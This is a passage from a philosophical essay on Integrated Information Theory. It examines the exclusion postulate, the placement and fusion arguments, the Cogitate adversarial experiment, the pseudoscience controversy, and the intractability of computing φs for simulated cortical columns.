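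The hybrid also differs from standard functionalism. Functionalists usually ask whether a system performs particular functions, such as broadcasting information widely or monitoring its own states, and a slice of visual cortex may perform none of them. They have no general reason to care which modelled network has the highest φs. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), nobody has a principled way to tell which input-output functions amount to a global workspace. This is a problem for functionalists, but solving it would not add the exclusion postulate to their theory.

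The table compares standard IIT with the hybrid, in the form that applies exclusion only among modelled neurons.

| Where the slice is | φs of the physical parts (standard IIT) | φs of the modelled network (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|
| In a dish, as living tissue | It could become a complex, or contain one, if its neurons stay integrated | The same, because the neurons are both the network and the physical parts |
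| On a conventional computer | No complex matches the slice, whether the program models it alone or as part of a brain | It could be a complex when the program models it alone, and lose that status inside a larger model with a higher φs |
| On a neuromorphic chip | It could be a complex if each neuron has its own circuit and the circuits affect one another directly in loops | The same as on a conventional computer, even if many neurons share one circuit |

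## The objection that nothing inside the piece need change

The exclusion postulate implies that a piece of brain could gain an experience even though nothing inside it had changed. When surgeons isolate living cortex, a great deal changes inside it, as the slow waves after hemispherotomy show. But the objection requires only a possible case, and the four-unit network is one.

All four units in that network are off, and the whole network excludes the pair AB. Suppose somebody cuts only the connections from A and B to C and D, at the end nearest C and D, and the severed inputs stay off. A and B are still off, still affect each other as before, and still receive no signals from C and D. But AB is now a complex, because it no longer affects C and D and so cannot belong to a larger complex.

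The general objection is that if IIT is true, a fragment can go from having no experience of its own to having one while its parts, their states, their effects on one another and the signals they receive all stay the same. Its consciousness then depends on what it is attached to. Most people assume that consciousness does not work like this. If somebody pumps the oxygen out of a room, the people in it lose consciousness, but only because the lack of oxygen affects their brains.

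Philosophers call a property intrinsic if a thing has it because of how that thing is, whatever else exists. Height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, since a taller person can walk in. Having the highest φs of all overlapping systems looks much more like being the tallest than like height.

### Two identical pieces in different places

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, compares two physical duplicates instead of one piece before and after a cut. His argument runs as follows:

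1. System T has more integrated information than any system that overlaps it. S is a part of T, and the rest of T sends S signals.
2. By the exclusion postulate, S is not conscious, because it overlaps T.
3. Elsewhere there is an exact physical duplicate of S, called S*. Simple devices send S* the same signals at the same times as S receives from the rest of T.
4. No system that overlaps S* has more integrated information than S* has, so S* is conscious.
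5. If a property is intrinsic, then whenever a thing has it, every physical duplicate of that thing has it too.
6. S* is conscious and S is not, so according to IIT consciousness is not intrinsic.

The fifth premise follows the philosopher David Lewis. A duplicate of a person must have the same blood type and body temperature, but could be in a different place or have no access to Wi-Fi.

Fallon and Blackmon (2021), in *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution*, call this the placement argument and apply it to one of Tononi's teaching examples. The example has five logic gates, A to E. The set ABC is the complex, so its subset AB is not conscious. A duplicate pair, AB*, sits among devices that send preset signals, like the pins on a music-box cylinder. AB* is conscious if neither of its gates alone has more integrated information than the pair.

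The fourth premise is the one to check, because random signals could destroy the integration of S*. But a recording played in a fixed order does not have to destroy it, as the pair AB in the four-unit network showed, and one such case is enough for the argument.

Blackmon argues that IIT seems to imply that simple "zombies" exist, meaning beings physically identical to conscious ones but without consciousness. Philosophers usually ask only whether zombies are conceivable. Blackmon also imagines neuroscientists who build a person's main complex into a larger, more integrated system, while making sure that its neurons go through exactly the states they would have gone through anyway. The original subject would no longer exist. A further consequence Blackmon draws is that anyone who knew that IIT was true, and that they were conscious, could deduce without further evidence that they were not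 part of a more integrated system. A duplicate inside such a system would go through the same physical steps and get the wrong answer.

"Zombie" is a slightly misleading word here, though. No experience accompanies a standard zombie's brain activity, while S contributes to the experience of T, as a column in the visual cortex may contribute to what a person sees. Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, distinguishes being conscious as a whole from forming part of a greater conscious whole. S* is conscious as a whole, while S only forms part of T. This makes the difference between the duplicates less bizarre, but it is still a difference in the number of subjects that comes from the surroundings.

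### Joining two minds by degrees

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch predict a gradual version of this effect. They imagine weakening the 200 million fibres of the corpus callosum little by little. At some point, a minimal further loss of traffic would split one experience into two, because the integrated information of the whole would fall below that of each hemisphere by itself. In *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, Mørch (2019) describes the reverse case, in which two streams of consciousness merge into one as a split brain heals, although the repair need only alter the fibres between the hemispheres.

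Brains in separate heads could in principle merge in the same way. Tononi and Koch accept that two people in conversation form a system with some integrated information, but it has far less than either brain, so there is no joint subject. If engineers joined the two brains with artificial nerve fibres and kept adding more, exclusion would replace the two subjects with one once the joint system had more integrated information than either brain.

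A variant of the four-unit network shows this happening. Each unit always responds to its partner in the pair AB or CD, but responds to the other pair only some of the time. When it does, it comes on if an odd number of the other three units were on. When it does not, it simply copies its partner. All four units are off. Albantakis and colleagues do not analyse this network, but their published equations give these values:

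| How often each unit responds to the other pair | φs of all four units | φs of each pair | Complexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 2 | AB and CD |
| 25% of the time | 0.68 | 1.79 | AB and CD |
| 50% of the time | 1.33 | 1.37 | AB and CD |
| 55% of the time | 1.49 | 1.33 | ABCD |
| Always | 4 | 2 | ABCD |

Two subjects become one at about 51%, even though the φs of each pair barely changes between 50% and 55% and the units stay off at every setting. A recording of their activity would look the same throughout.

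A sharp switch is not absurd in itself. There is no obvious sense in which a system could contain one and a half subjects, so a theory that forbids overlap has to put the change somewhere. It is harder to accept that the event triggering the switch can happen so far away. Mørch imagines a grid of brains, each linked to a few neighbours. Under IIT, the integrated information of a suitably connected grid grows with its size, while that of each brain stays the same. When engineers attach perhaps the trillionth brain, the grid's integrated information exceeds that of any single brain, and every brain loses its separate consciousness at once, even those far from the new link.

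Tononi told Mørch that noise in the connections would stop the grid's value from growing beyond some point, so real brains may be safe. Mørch replies that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle, and that conscious units simpler than brains might physically form one. Blackmon adds that the distant change would take effect instantly and so seem to violate causality. Mørch has a good answer. When a very tall person enters one end of a large hall, somebody at the other end instantly stops being the tallest, and no signal has to cross the room. Nobody could use the grid to send a message either, since nothing physical in the distant brains changes when the grid's value exceeds theirs.

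For the same reason, nobody could observe the switch. The people in the grid would go on saying they were conscious. According to Mørch, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel mainly objects that exclusion seems stipulative and lacks support from argument or evidence. The grid case gives this objection some force, because the postulate itself would be the only reason to think that a slight change far away would end a trillion separate experiences.

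### A choice that most theories face

Mørch argues that IIT is not alone in this trouble. Almost any theory of consciousness has to give up one of three claims:

- **Intrinsicality:** what a thing's consciousness consists in does not involve anything outside that thing, though outside events can cause changes in it.
- **Non-overlap:** conscious systems do not share parts with other conscious systems.
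- **Reductionism:** consciousness consists of more basic properties, as a wall consists of bricks.

Global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain, shows why the three conflict. A workspace missing one neuron would usually still be a workspace, and that slightly smaller workspace already exists within the intact brain. If being conscious is just being a workspace, and nothing outside a workspace affects whether it is conscious, then both are conscious, even though they share nearly all their neurons. A theorist can say that only the largest workspace is conscious, but this gives up intrinsicality, because whether a workspace is the largest depends on whether anything outside it extends it.

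Mørch finds the ways to avoid this choice implausible. A theory could require a workspace of one exact size, although people's brains differ. Or it could count only the smallest workspace, but then a child's consciousness would not grow as the workspace in its brain grew.

This is a fair defence of IIT against its rivals, but the rivals do not face the same problem about fragments. For a workspace theorist, the troublesome smaller systems are nearly whole brains. A single column presumably cannot broadcast anything across a brain, so the theorist can deny that it is ever conscious without comparing it with anything larger. IIT's requirements are so weak that two switches can meet them, so its problem extends to slices and columns.

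### Can IIT accept that surroundings matter?

The simplest response is to give up intrinsicality. This need not contradict IIT's first axiom, that experience exists intrinsically, because the matching postulate requires only that a system have causal power over itself. Mørch points out that a system can have such power and also depend on its relations to other things. She reads the axiom as meaning only that consciousness is not *purely* a matter of outside relations.

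This reply shows that IIT does not contradict itself, but it does not answer Blackmon, because his argument never uses IIT's sense of the word. S and S* affect themselves in the same way, yet only S* is conscious. Tononi and Koch's own comparison of experience to mass, as a fundamental property of certain physical systems, makes the difficulty plainer. A stone keeps its own mass when a builder sets it into a heavier wall.

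A defender of exclusion can still question why consciousness must be intrinsic in the ordinary sense. That belief comes from everyday cases in which surroundings affect consciousness only by changing the brain, and exclusion is consistent with all of them. It conflicts with the belief only when a larger complex forms or breaks up while the inside stays fixed, and nobody has experience of such cases that could support the intuition. The intuition is therefore some evidence against exclusion, but not decisive.

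The other reply is that T is one entity and S is not a second one inside it, so there was never an unconscious fragment to compare with S*. According to Fallon and Blackmon, Grasso and Tononi confirmed to them in 2021 that under IIT, AB and AB* would not be duplicates, because they do not have the same intrinsic existence.

Fallon and Blackmon test this reply by asking what a thing needs to exist. If it needs something else to interact with, then the universe does not exist, because there is nothing outside it. If it only needs to be *capable* of interacting, then the universe exists, but so does AB, which would affect other things if they were wired to it. They suggest that defenders of IIT could avoid this problem by treating the universe as existing only for the conscious beings in it. This move, which they describe as a Kantian turn, requires a large metaphysical commitment to defend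 a rule about neurons.

A more natural answer for IIT is that existing means having causal power over oneself. But this doesn't rule out AB either, because in the four-unit network the pair AB has such power, with a φs of 2, and one has to calculate that value before concluding that the whole network has the maximum φs. The original problem also remains in another form. As Fallon and Blackmon observe, whether AB exists would depend on its surroundings, so existence itself would not be intrinsic.

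The objection does not require AB to be an entity, only two neurons in certain states with certain effects on each other. Those neurons support a subject of their own in one place, but two neurons exactly like them do not in another. The reply does correct the misleading picture of a small mind lying dormant in the column until somebody frees it. According to IIT, no such mind exists there.

### Allowing minds to overlap

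Blackmon would rather drop the exclusion postulate. A litre of water has a temperature and a mass, and so does each half of it. Physicists do not say that only one of these volumes really has those properties, and Blackmon sees no reason why consciousness should be different.

Philosophers have often ruled out overlapping subjects without much argument. Blackmon cites Hilary Putnam, whose early functionalism included a clause to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single subject that feels pain. Trenton Merricks objected that if many overlapping beings were sitting in his chair and thinking his thoughts, some would not survive a haircut and his marriage would be polygamous. Peter Unger found it disturbing that a vast number of subjects might be tasting the same chocolate. These reactions show that overlap is hard to believe, but they don't show that it is false.

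Putnam's clause also differs from exclusion. If it means that nothing with pain-feeling parts can itself feel pain, it rules out pain in the whole, however integrated the whole is. IIT attributes consciousness only to the more integrated system, whether that is the larger or the smaller one.

Blackmon cites the Wada test as positive evidence of overlap. In this test, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere at a time to find out where a patient's language and memory are located. He quotes a patient who remembered looking at an object while the left side was asleep and finding that every word was on the tip of the tongue. Blackmon argues that noticing a loss requires having been conscious before it. Since a different hemisphere notices the loss each time, he concludes that each must have been conscious before the test, while also belonging to a larger conscious system.

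A defender of exclusion would say that the complex shrinks into the waking hemisphere and expands again afterwards. Blackmon replies that the hemisphere must then either have false memories of being conscious or remember what it was like to be a different subject. The second option is less strange than he suggests, because Tononi and Koch already expect the main complex to expand, shrink and move within a brain. Under IIT, then, people routinely remember experiences that a somewhat different set of neurons supported. The waking hemisphere still contains memory traces formed earlier, which it can use to notice that something is missing.

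Both views therefore predict that patients will notice the loss. Blackmon considers the overlap hypothesis "substantially confirmed", but he contrasts it with waking up without any memories, which exclusion does not predict. The patient's description also came later, when both hemispheres were awake again.

Dropping exclusion would not make consciousness fully intrinsic either. Mørch notes that integrated information depends on background conditions, and Tononi confirmed to her that changing these conditions alone can alter how much of it a system has. Similarly, the pair AB in the four-unit network lost its φs when D alone was cut off. Blackmon accepts the point and compares integrated information to weight, which varies with gravity. He suggests that theorists should look for something that corresponds to mass, but nobody has yet said what that would be.

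### Mørch's way out

Mørch thinks IIT would do best to give up reductionism. Having the most integrated information would then cause an experience but not constitute it. A cause can depend on comparisons even if its effect does not. For example, winning a race depends on how the other runners do, but the joy it causes is a state of the winner alone.

The usual worry about such views is that if physical causes are enough to explain everything a body does, a separate non-physical experience would have no effects. Mørch avoids this with Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only how things relate to one another, and that consciousness, or something close to it, is the inner nature of those things.

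She combines it with the fusion view, which holds that simple conscious things can merge into a single consciousness and lose their separate ones. The merged consciousness takes over the role the simple ones had, so it is not idle. IIT would supply the missing law that fusion occurs whenever a system comes to have more integrated information than any system overlapping it.

Mørch argues that because even atoms and protons have some integrated information, IIT is already nearly committed to simple particles having experiences, which most people would hesitate to believe. The main added drawback for IIT is a fundamental law of fusion, which she considers more acceptable than giving up either of the other two claims.

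This solution replaces IIT's central claim, that an experience *is* a cause-effect structure, with a causal law. In the grid of brains, the law would also have to act instantly across great distances. Mørch admits that the comparison with the tallest person may not help here, because it concerns what a property consists in, not what causes it. In her paper on Russellian panpsychism, she argues that IIT and Russellian panpsychism are incompatible as they stand, because of how IIT determines the grain of a conscious system. One of her two proposed repairs would modify the exclusion postulate.

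Blackmon objects that S and S* would still be physically identical but differ in consciousness. So by his definition, nothing has improved. Mørch can answer that if consciousness is more than physical structure, physical duplicates need not be duplicates in every respect. That is consistent, but anyone troubled that two identical pieces of brain could differ in consciousness will still be troubled.

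### What this means for a fragment

If exclusion stands, isolating a piece of brain can create a subject. This is true whether a defender of IIT accepts that surroundings matter or adopts Mørch's solution, since her law of fusion uses the same maximum. A column that had fused with the surrounding cortex would have its own experience once it was isolated and had the highest φs.

If minds can overlap and any system with positive φs is conscious, an integrated column was already conscious before it was cut out of the brain, and the cut could at most change its experience. The number of subjects would probably fall, because every subject with neurons on both sides of the cut would disappear.

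Even without exclusion, isolation could sometimes create a subject, because a fragment's φs can rise from zero. One example is a system of three units, all currently off, in which each unit comes on if exactly one of the other two was on. Under the published equations, the pair AB has a φs of zero, because the present state doesn't determine whether C was on a moment ago. If somebody cuts C off and the severed inputs stay silent, A and B copy each other and their φs rises to 2.

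If consciousness requires a whole organism, or a system that performs functions a column cannot, then the column has no experience before or after the cut, however integrated it is. A larger fragment might still meet the functional requirement. An isolated hemisphere, for example, could perhaps keep enough of its frontal and parietal circuits to sustain a workspace, but it would not be a whole organism.

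## How well supported the theory and its exclusion postulate are

Which of these outcomes to expect for a fragment depends on the evidence for IIT and for its exclusion postulate. The public argument has mostly been about whether IIT is science. But IIT could be scientific and still be false, and evidence for IIT may not be evidence for its exclusion postulate.

### The charge of pseudoscience

In June 2023, the Cogitate consortium announced the first results of an experiment comparing IIT with global workspace theory. Christof Koch, a prominent defender of IIT, also conceded a bet he had made with the philosopher David Chalmers in 1998 that somebody would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Press reports treated IIT as a leading theory. That September, 124 researchers, including the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, published an open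 letter calling IIT pseudoscience.

*The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023), an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the main complaints. The signatories argued that the experiment tested only "idiosyncratic predictions" with no real logical connection to IIT's core ideas. They also objected that IIT would or might count an inactive grid of logic gates, organoids, very early human fetuses and perhaps plants as conscious. In their view, the label "pseudoscience" should apply until somebody can test the theory as a whole. They feared that IIT could otherwise influence the care of coma patients, the regulation of AI, research on organoids and the abortion debate.

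An isolated piece of cortex would fit on that list. A surprising implication gives us reason to doubt a theory, especially if we are sure the implication is false, but it doesn't make the theory unscientific. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, replied that consciousness in organoids is not a wild idea and that regulators have seriously considered it. He found only the grid truly counterintuitive, and pointed out that under IIT it would have no more than a bare sense of space.

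That reply doesn't address the grid adequately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used IIT's formulas to argue that a large enough arrangement of inactive logic gates would be far more conscious than any human. Tononi accepts this and says an even simpler arrangement would be enough. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to think IIT is false, which is a different objection from the one in the letter.

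Chalmers thought that IIT had many problems but that calling it pseudoscience was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He worried that policymakers would think the charge applied to all consciousness research. This concern is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the word is accurate.

Many of the signatories restated their case in a *Nature Neuroscience* commentary, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (2025), arguing that IIT's core claims are metaphysical and lack empirical support. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025), which lists 16 peer-reviewed studies as tests of those claims. They described the dispute as a clash between two paradigms, their own and the functionalist view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. The New York Times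 (2025) quotes them as saying that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

In a third commentary, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) defended IIT's standing as science while accepting that the evidence for it is limited. Scientific American quotes their claim that consciousness researchers have "the right to be wrong". Seth attributed the letter to a field in which everyone has their own theory and the theories need to become more precise.

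The critics are right that what experimenters measure is far removed from what IIT claims. No experiment has tested whether an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, but the mathematical or computational core of other theories is also untested. "Pseudoscience" is a poor description of IIT, even if it turns out to be wrong, because its proponents agreed in advance on results that would count against it, and experimenters then found one of them. In Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, Liad Mudrik, who co-led the Cogitate experiment, defends IIT's testability by pointing out that her team "managed to falsify one of its predictions".

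### Systems that behave alike

A more serious argument that nobody can test IIT uses the feed-forward circuits that can copy the behaviour of any network with loops. Adrien Doerig and colleagues set it out in *The unfolding argument* (2019). In outline:

1. Researchers find out whether someone is conscious from what that person does, including what they say.
2. For any network with loops, there is a feed-forward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
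3. The two networks would therefore give the same reports in every experiment.
4. According to IIT, the network with loops can be conscious, while the feed-forward one has a φs of zero and cannot be.

If the feed-forward network's reports are evidence that it is conscious, IIT is false. If they are not, it is unclear why anyone should accept the other network's identical reports as evidence for IIT. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or outside science. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, a paper about restoring activity in dead brains, also takes the argument to show a problem with the theory's testability.

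Defenders of IIT can accept all four steps and still reject the conclusion. Tononi and Boly hold that researchers have to validate the theory on human beings, who know from their own case that they are conscious, and can then use the validated theory to draw inferences about anything else. Human brains are full of loops, and none is feed-forward. Researchers can compare the same person's brain in wakefulness and in dreamless sleep, or before and after an injury, and trust the person's reports for the usual reasons. If φs were just as high in dreamless sleep as in wakefulness, that would count heavily against IIT, whatever is true of feed-forward copies.

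This is a good answer, partly because the argument would count against any theory on which consciousness depends on how a system works inside and not only on what it does. For example, many neuroscientists think that feedback between visual areas is essential for seeing, and a feed-forward copy would raise the same problem for their view.

If the evidence for IIT comes from people who can say what they experience, it is strongest for whole adult brains and weaker for isolated pieces. An isolated piece is made of the same material, but it is much smaller, may behave very differently after losing its inputs, and can't report anything.

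### The Cogitate experiment

The best test of IIT so far is the one that led to the letter. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the full results. The test compared IIT with the version of global workspace theory that gives the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central role. Proponents of both theories, including Tononi, Koch and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, agreed beforehand on the predictions and the criteria for failure. Other researchers then collected and analysed the data.

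The experiment had 256 participants. Functional MRI was used to scan 120 of them, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and facing left, right or forwards. They had to spot two targets in each block, so many of the other pictures were irrelevant to their task. For MRI and MEG, the researchers tuned their methods on a third of the data and reported results from the rest.

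| Question | IIT's prediction and result | Global workspace theory's prediction and result |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of an experience? | Mainly in the rear of the cortex, with nothing added by the front. Passed | Also in the prefrontal cortex. True of a picture's category, but mostly not of its orientation |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity in the rear lasts as long as the picture. Met the agreed criteria, but not for orientation | A burst of prefrontal activity at the start and another at the end. Only the first appeared |
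| Which areas are in contact? | Early and later visual areas stay synchronised throughout. Failed | The prefrontal cortex and later visual areas synchronise briefly. Failed on the agreed measure, but appeared on a later exploratory one |

A classifier using electrodes in the rear of the cortex could tell faces from objects more than 95% of the time, for about as long as the picture lasted. With prefrontal electrodes, it was right about 70% of the time, and only for a few tenths of a second. Adding the prefrontal signals to those from the rear did not make it more accurate.

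The evidence for lasting activity was weaker. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes in the rear of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, including 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces. Information about which way a face was pointing faded there after half a second, although participants presumably kept seeing the face. Global workspace theory did worse, since none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts of activity at both the start and the end of the picture's display. The MEG data didn't fit either theory's prediction about timing.

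IIT's clear failure was on synchronisation. Early and later visual areas synchronised for less than three quarters of a second, at lower frequencies than predicted, and mostly because both were responding to the picture's appearance. Ferrante and colleagues call this the most direct challenge to IIT. They add that sparse coverage may explain the result, since only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But MEG recordings, which don't depend on where surgeons put electrodes, didn't show the predicted pattern either.

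IIT therefore did best on the predictions it shares with other theories. Several theories place visual experience in the rear of the cortex. Ferrante and colleagues did not treat that prediction as critical for IIT, because φs concerns a system's effects on itself, not what an outside observer can decode from it. Some rival theories may also predict lasting activity. The prediction of sustained synchronisation, which was the most distinctive of the three predictions, failed.

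The passes are also weak evidence because participants saw every picture clearly, so activity that lasted as long as the picture might come from processing an image that was still there rather than from experiencing it. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they designed the experiment to find failures, since a mechanism that is necessary for consciousness should be present whenever someone plainly sees something. That is reasonable, but it makes the failures more informative than the passes.

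It is less clear what the failure refutes. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, published in October 2026, argues that neither theory's central prediction survived the experiment, but that the main lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories. This matters especially for IIT, which defines φs by what would happen if somebody intervened on the units, because the Cogitate researchers only recorded activity. IIT's proponents needed extra assumptions about the cortex to predict synchronised activity from φs, and they could give up one of these assumptions and keep the formulas. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that both sides could do this. By the same reasoning, the predictions that passed give little support to IIT's formulas.

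### Later tests and opinion in the field

This was one of two experiments the Cogitate team devised, according to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. Another group, which includes Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache, is testing the same two theories in animals. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe the plans for monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. In animals, researchers can record many single neurons, which they can rarely do in people.

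IIT also predicts that inactivating neurons that were already silent should change what someone experiences, and very few other theories share this prediction. It is one of the points in dispute in INTREPID, a separate collaboration that tests IIT against theories on which the brain perceives by predicting its input. Finding such a change would be much better evidence for IIT than the location of visual activity, because it would concern what neurons could do and not only what they are doing.

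Many researchers take IIT seriously without being convinced of it. In Nautilus in 2023, Seth cited a survey at the field's main annual conference in which nearly half of respondents called the theory "definitely promising" or "probably promising". After the letter, an anonymous online survey asked researchers who had published papers on theories of consciousness in the previous ten years whether they agreed with it. Only 60 replied. Of these, 8% agreed "fully", 20% did "not at all" agree and the rest were in between. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, so the exact percentages mean little.

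Calling IIT "promising" is also a weak endorsement. A researcher could find it promising because it inspired a useful test for unresponsive patients, and still think that exclusion is a mistake. A 2022 review that Scientific American cites found 101 empirical studies involving IIT, but a study can involve the theory without testing the parts that matter for brain fragments.

### Why the experiments hardly touch exclusion

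A rival to IIT could keep the same formulas and φs values but drop the ban on overlap. Every system with a positive φs would then have an experience. The system with the highest φs would have the experience that the person reports, and the others would be subjects whose experiences go unreported.

The rival makes all the same predictions as IIT about the Cogitate experiment. It puts the reported experience in the rear of the cortex and expects activity there to last as long as the picture, and its prediction about synchronisation fails in the same way. It can also explain why consciousness survives damage to the cerebellum but not dreamless sleep, because these explanations depend on whether φ is high or low, not on whether subjects overlap. Tononi's 2004 version of IIT already accounted for split brains and the role of the retina, although it allowed a weaker complex to contain a stronger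 one.

In the intact four-unit network, the whole, all six pairs and all four sets of three units have a positive φs.

| | With exclusion | With overlap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects in the intact network | 1 | 11 |
| Subjects after a cut between AB and CD, with severed inputs stuck at off | 2 | 2 |

Both theories use the same transition table, so they make the same predictions about what every unit will do in every state and after every intervention. If the units controlled a voice, it would say the same things whether there was one subject or eleven.

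In practice, exclusion can't be tested by isolating a fragment of brain and finding out whether it became conscious, because the fragment has no way to report experience. An isolated hemisphere has no access to speech, and a column of visual cortex has no language. Connecting the column to a device that turned its activity into words would not solve the problem, because the device's designer would have chosen the words, and the column would drive the device in the same way whether or not it had any experience. The connection itself would not interfere with the test, since under IIT a device that only received signals could not belong to a complex with the column.

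Enabling a larger fragment to speak would not provide evidence for or against exclusion either. As the table shows, the two theories make the same prediction about what happens after the cut. They differ on whether the fragment had its own experience while it was still part of the brain, when anything it contributed to speech was also part of the whole brain's activity. Speech from an isolated fragment could still provide evidence for IIT over a theory that requires a whole organism.

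Memory doesn't help much in deciding between the two theories. Suppose doctors isolated part of a person's brain for an hour, reconnected it and asked what the hour had been like. Memory traces formed in the isolated part might produce a report, but both theories predict that. Researchers also couldn't look for the moment when two subjects merge into one, because people's reports need not change then.

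A calculation could provide evidence against exclusion, though. Suppose we calculated the φs of every system in a waking brain and found the highest values in tiny, tightly linked groups of neurons that together made up the whole cortex. IIT with exclusion would then imply that the brain contained only tiny subjects and no rich experience of a whole scene. Since people do have such experiences, either exclusion or the φs formula would have to be rejected. The rival theory would be more likely to survive, because large systems with a positive φs could still be conscious.

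If instead the highest φs belonged to a large system in the back of the cortex, with borders that matched the effects of brain damage and a time step that matched the pace of experience, that would be impressive evidence that the system with the highest φs carries a person's experience, which is the positive half of the postulate. It would not support the negative half, that overlapping systems have no experience at all. Nobody has described an observation that would support the negative half directly, so the case for it will probably continue to rest on simplicity and on the disputed principle of maximal existence.

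The positive half matters more for an isolated column, because the negative half is needed only to claim that the column was not a subject before it was cut out.

### Why nobody can calculate φs for a slice

The calculation needed to test exclusion is infeasible for any real piece of cortex, because the number of candidate systems and the number of ways to divide each one both grow very quickly as the number of units increases.

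| Units | Candidate systems | Ways to divide the largest candidate into parts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 63 | 202 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,974 |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 52 trillion |
| 50 | About 1 quadrillion | A 48-digit number |

The last column understates the computation needed, because it leaves out the choice of whether to cut each part's inputs, outputs or both. *Beyond mimicry* describes the computation as growing exponentially with the size of the system, and the number of divisions grows even faster.

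To fill in the transition table for living tissue directly, an experimenter would have to put the neurons into every possible state before the calculation could start. For 50 neurons, at 30 milliseconds a state, trying each state once would take about a million years, and noisy neurons would need many repetitions. The experimenter could instead estimate how each neuron responds to its inputs and build the table from that, but any error in the estimates would carry over into φs. A simulated network avoids this problem because the programmer already knows its equations, but the calculation is still impossible.

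Finding one partition that changes nothing proves that a system's φs is zero and that the system is therefore not a complex. This rules out a one-way chain without a full search. But showing that a fragment *is* a complex requires ruling out every weaker partition of it and every overlapping system with a higher φs, which nobody can do unless the fragment is very small or very regular.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. Angus Leung and colleagues (2021) applied an earlier version of IIT's mathematics to small sets of recordings from the brains of flies, and found that integrated information fell under anaesthesia. This is encouraging, but it covers only a few recorded signals and doesn't show where the complexes in a fly's brain are. *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, a study of model neurons from March 2026, also uses the measure from IIT 3.0, which differs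 from φs.

Other measures are easier to calculate from recordings of activity, but none has a proven relationship to the value that IIT defines. Pedro Mediano, Anil Seth and Adam Barrett compared several of them in *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) and found that they could behave quite differently even in very small networks. The perturbational complexity index has performed best in patients, but it gives a single score for the response to a pulse and doesn't identify the border of a complex.

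Approximation is a particular problem for exclusion, because under the postulate a small difference in φs can determine whether a system has any experience at all. In the four-unit network whose two pairs responded to each other half the time, each pair's φs was only about 3% higher than the whole network's, so a measure that was wrong by 5% could give the wrong number of subjects. A substitute measure might show that waking cortex is more integrated than sleeping cortex and still be useless for deciding which of two overlapping systems is conscious.

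Tononi and Boly themselves say that too little is known about the physical substrate of most systems other than healthy adult humans for IIT to give a reliable answer.

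## What follows for simulating slices and columns alone

A laboratory that wants to simulate a cortical column will not know the column's φs when it decides whether to run the simulation. The argument about isolated pieces could be read as a reason to wait until the laboratory can simulate the whole brain, in which the column would have no separate experience.

That reasoning compares the simulated column with a column inside a brain, but the simulated column was never part of a brain, so the laboratory isn't choosing between the two. If the laboratory doesn't run the column, it will run nothing, run a larger model or do the experiment on an animal.

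If the hardware is of a kind on which IIT allows modelled neurons to form a complex, running the column may create a small subject, and running a whole brain may create one whose experience is as rich as a person's. The exclusion postulate removes one reason not to worry about the column, which is that it is only part of a brain, but it gives no reason to think that a whole brain would be safer to build.

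The intact brain is the right comparison only if the larger system would be running anyway. A laboratory already emulating an entire cortex on such hardware could study one column in place, which would add no conscious subject, or copy the column and run it separately, which might add one.

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports the suggestion that virtual laboratory animals could replace real ones. If simulating a column spares a live mouse, even someone who takes IIT seriously should usually prefer the simulation, because the evidence that mice can suffer is far better than the evidence that columns can.

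### One whole or many pieces

Suppose a laboratory has a neuromorphic system with a separate circuit for each of a million neurons, and can run them as one connected sheet or as 100 separate columns of 10,000 neurons each. If the sheet and each of the columns were complexes, the two plans would compare as follows.

| Measure | One sheet | 100 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 1 | 100 |
| Neurons supporting an experience | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
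| Total Φ | Probably far higher | Probably far lower |

If we count subjects, the columns are a hundred times worse than the sheet. If we count neurons, the two plans are equally bad, and if we count Φ, the sheet is worse, perhaps enormously so.

The gap in Φ arises because the number of possible relations grows much faster than the number of units. Under the upper limits that Tononi and Boly cite, two units can specify at most 3 distinctions and 7 relations, with a Φ of at most 14 ibits. Four units can specify up to 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations, with a Φ of up to about 5,000 ibits. Splitting a four-unit complex into two pairs therefore lowers the limit from about 5,000 ibits to 28 for the two pairs combined.

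Real networks can fall far short of these limits, though. The five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed has only 4,760 of about 2.1 billion possible relations, and its Φ is below even the limit for a pair. A larger complex can have a much higher Φ than its pieces would, and in a brain it normally should, but size alone doesn't guarantee it.

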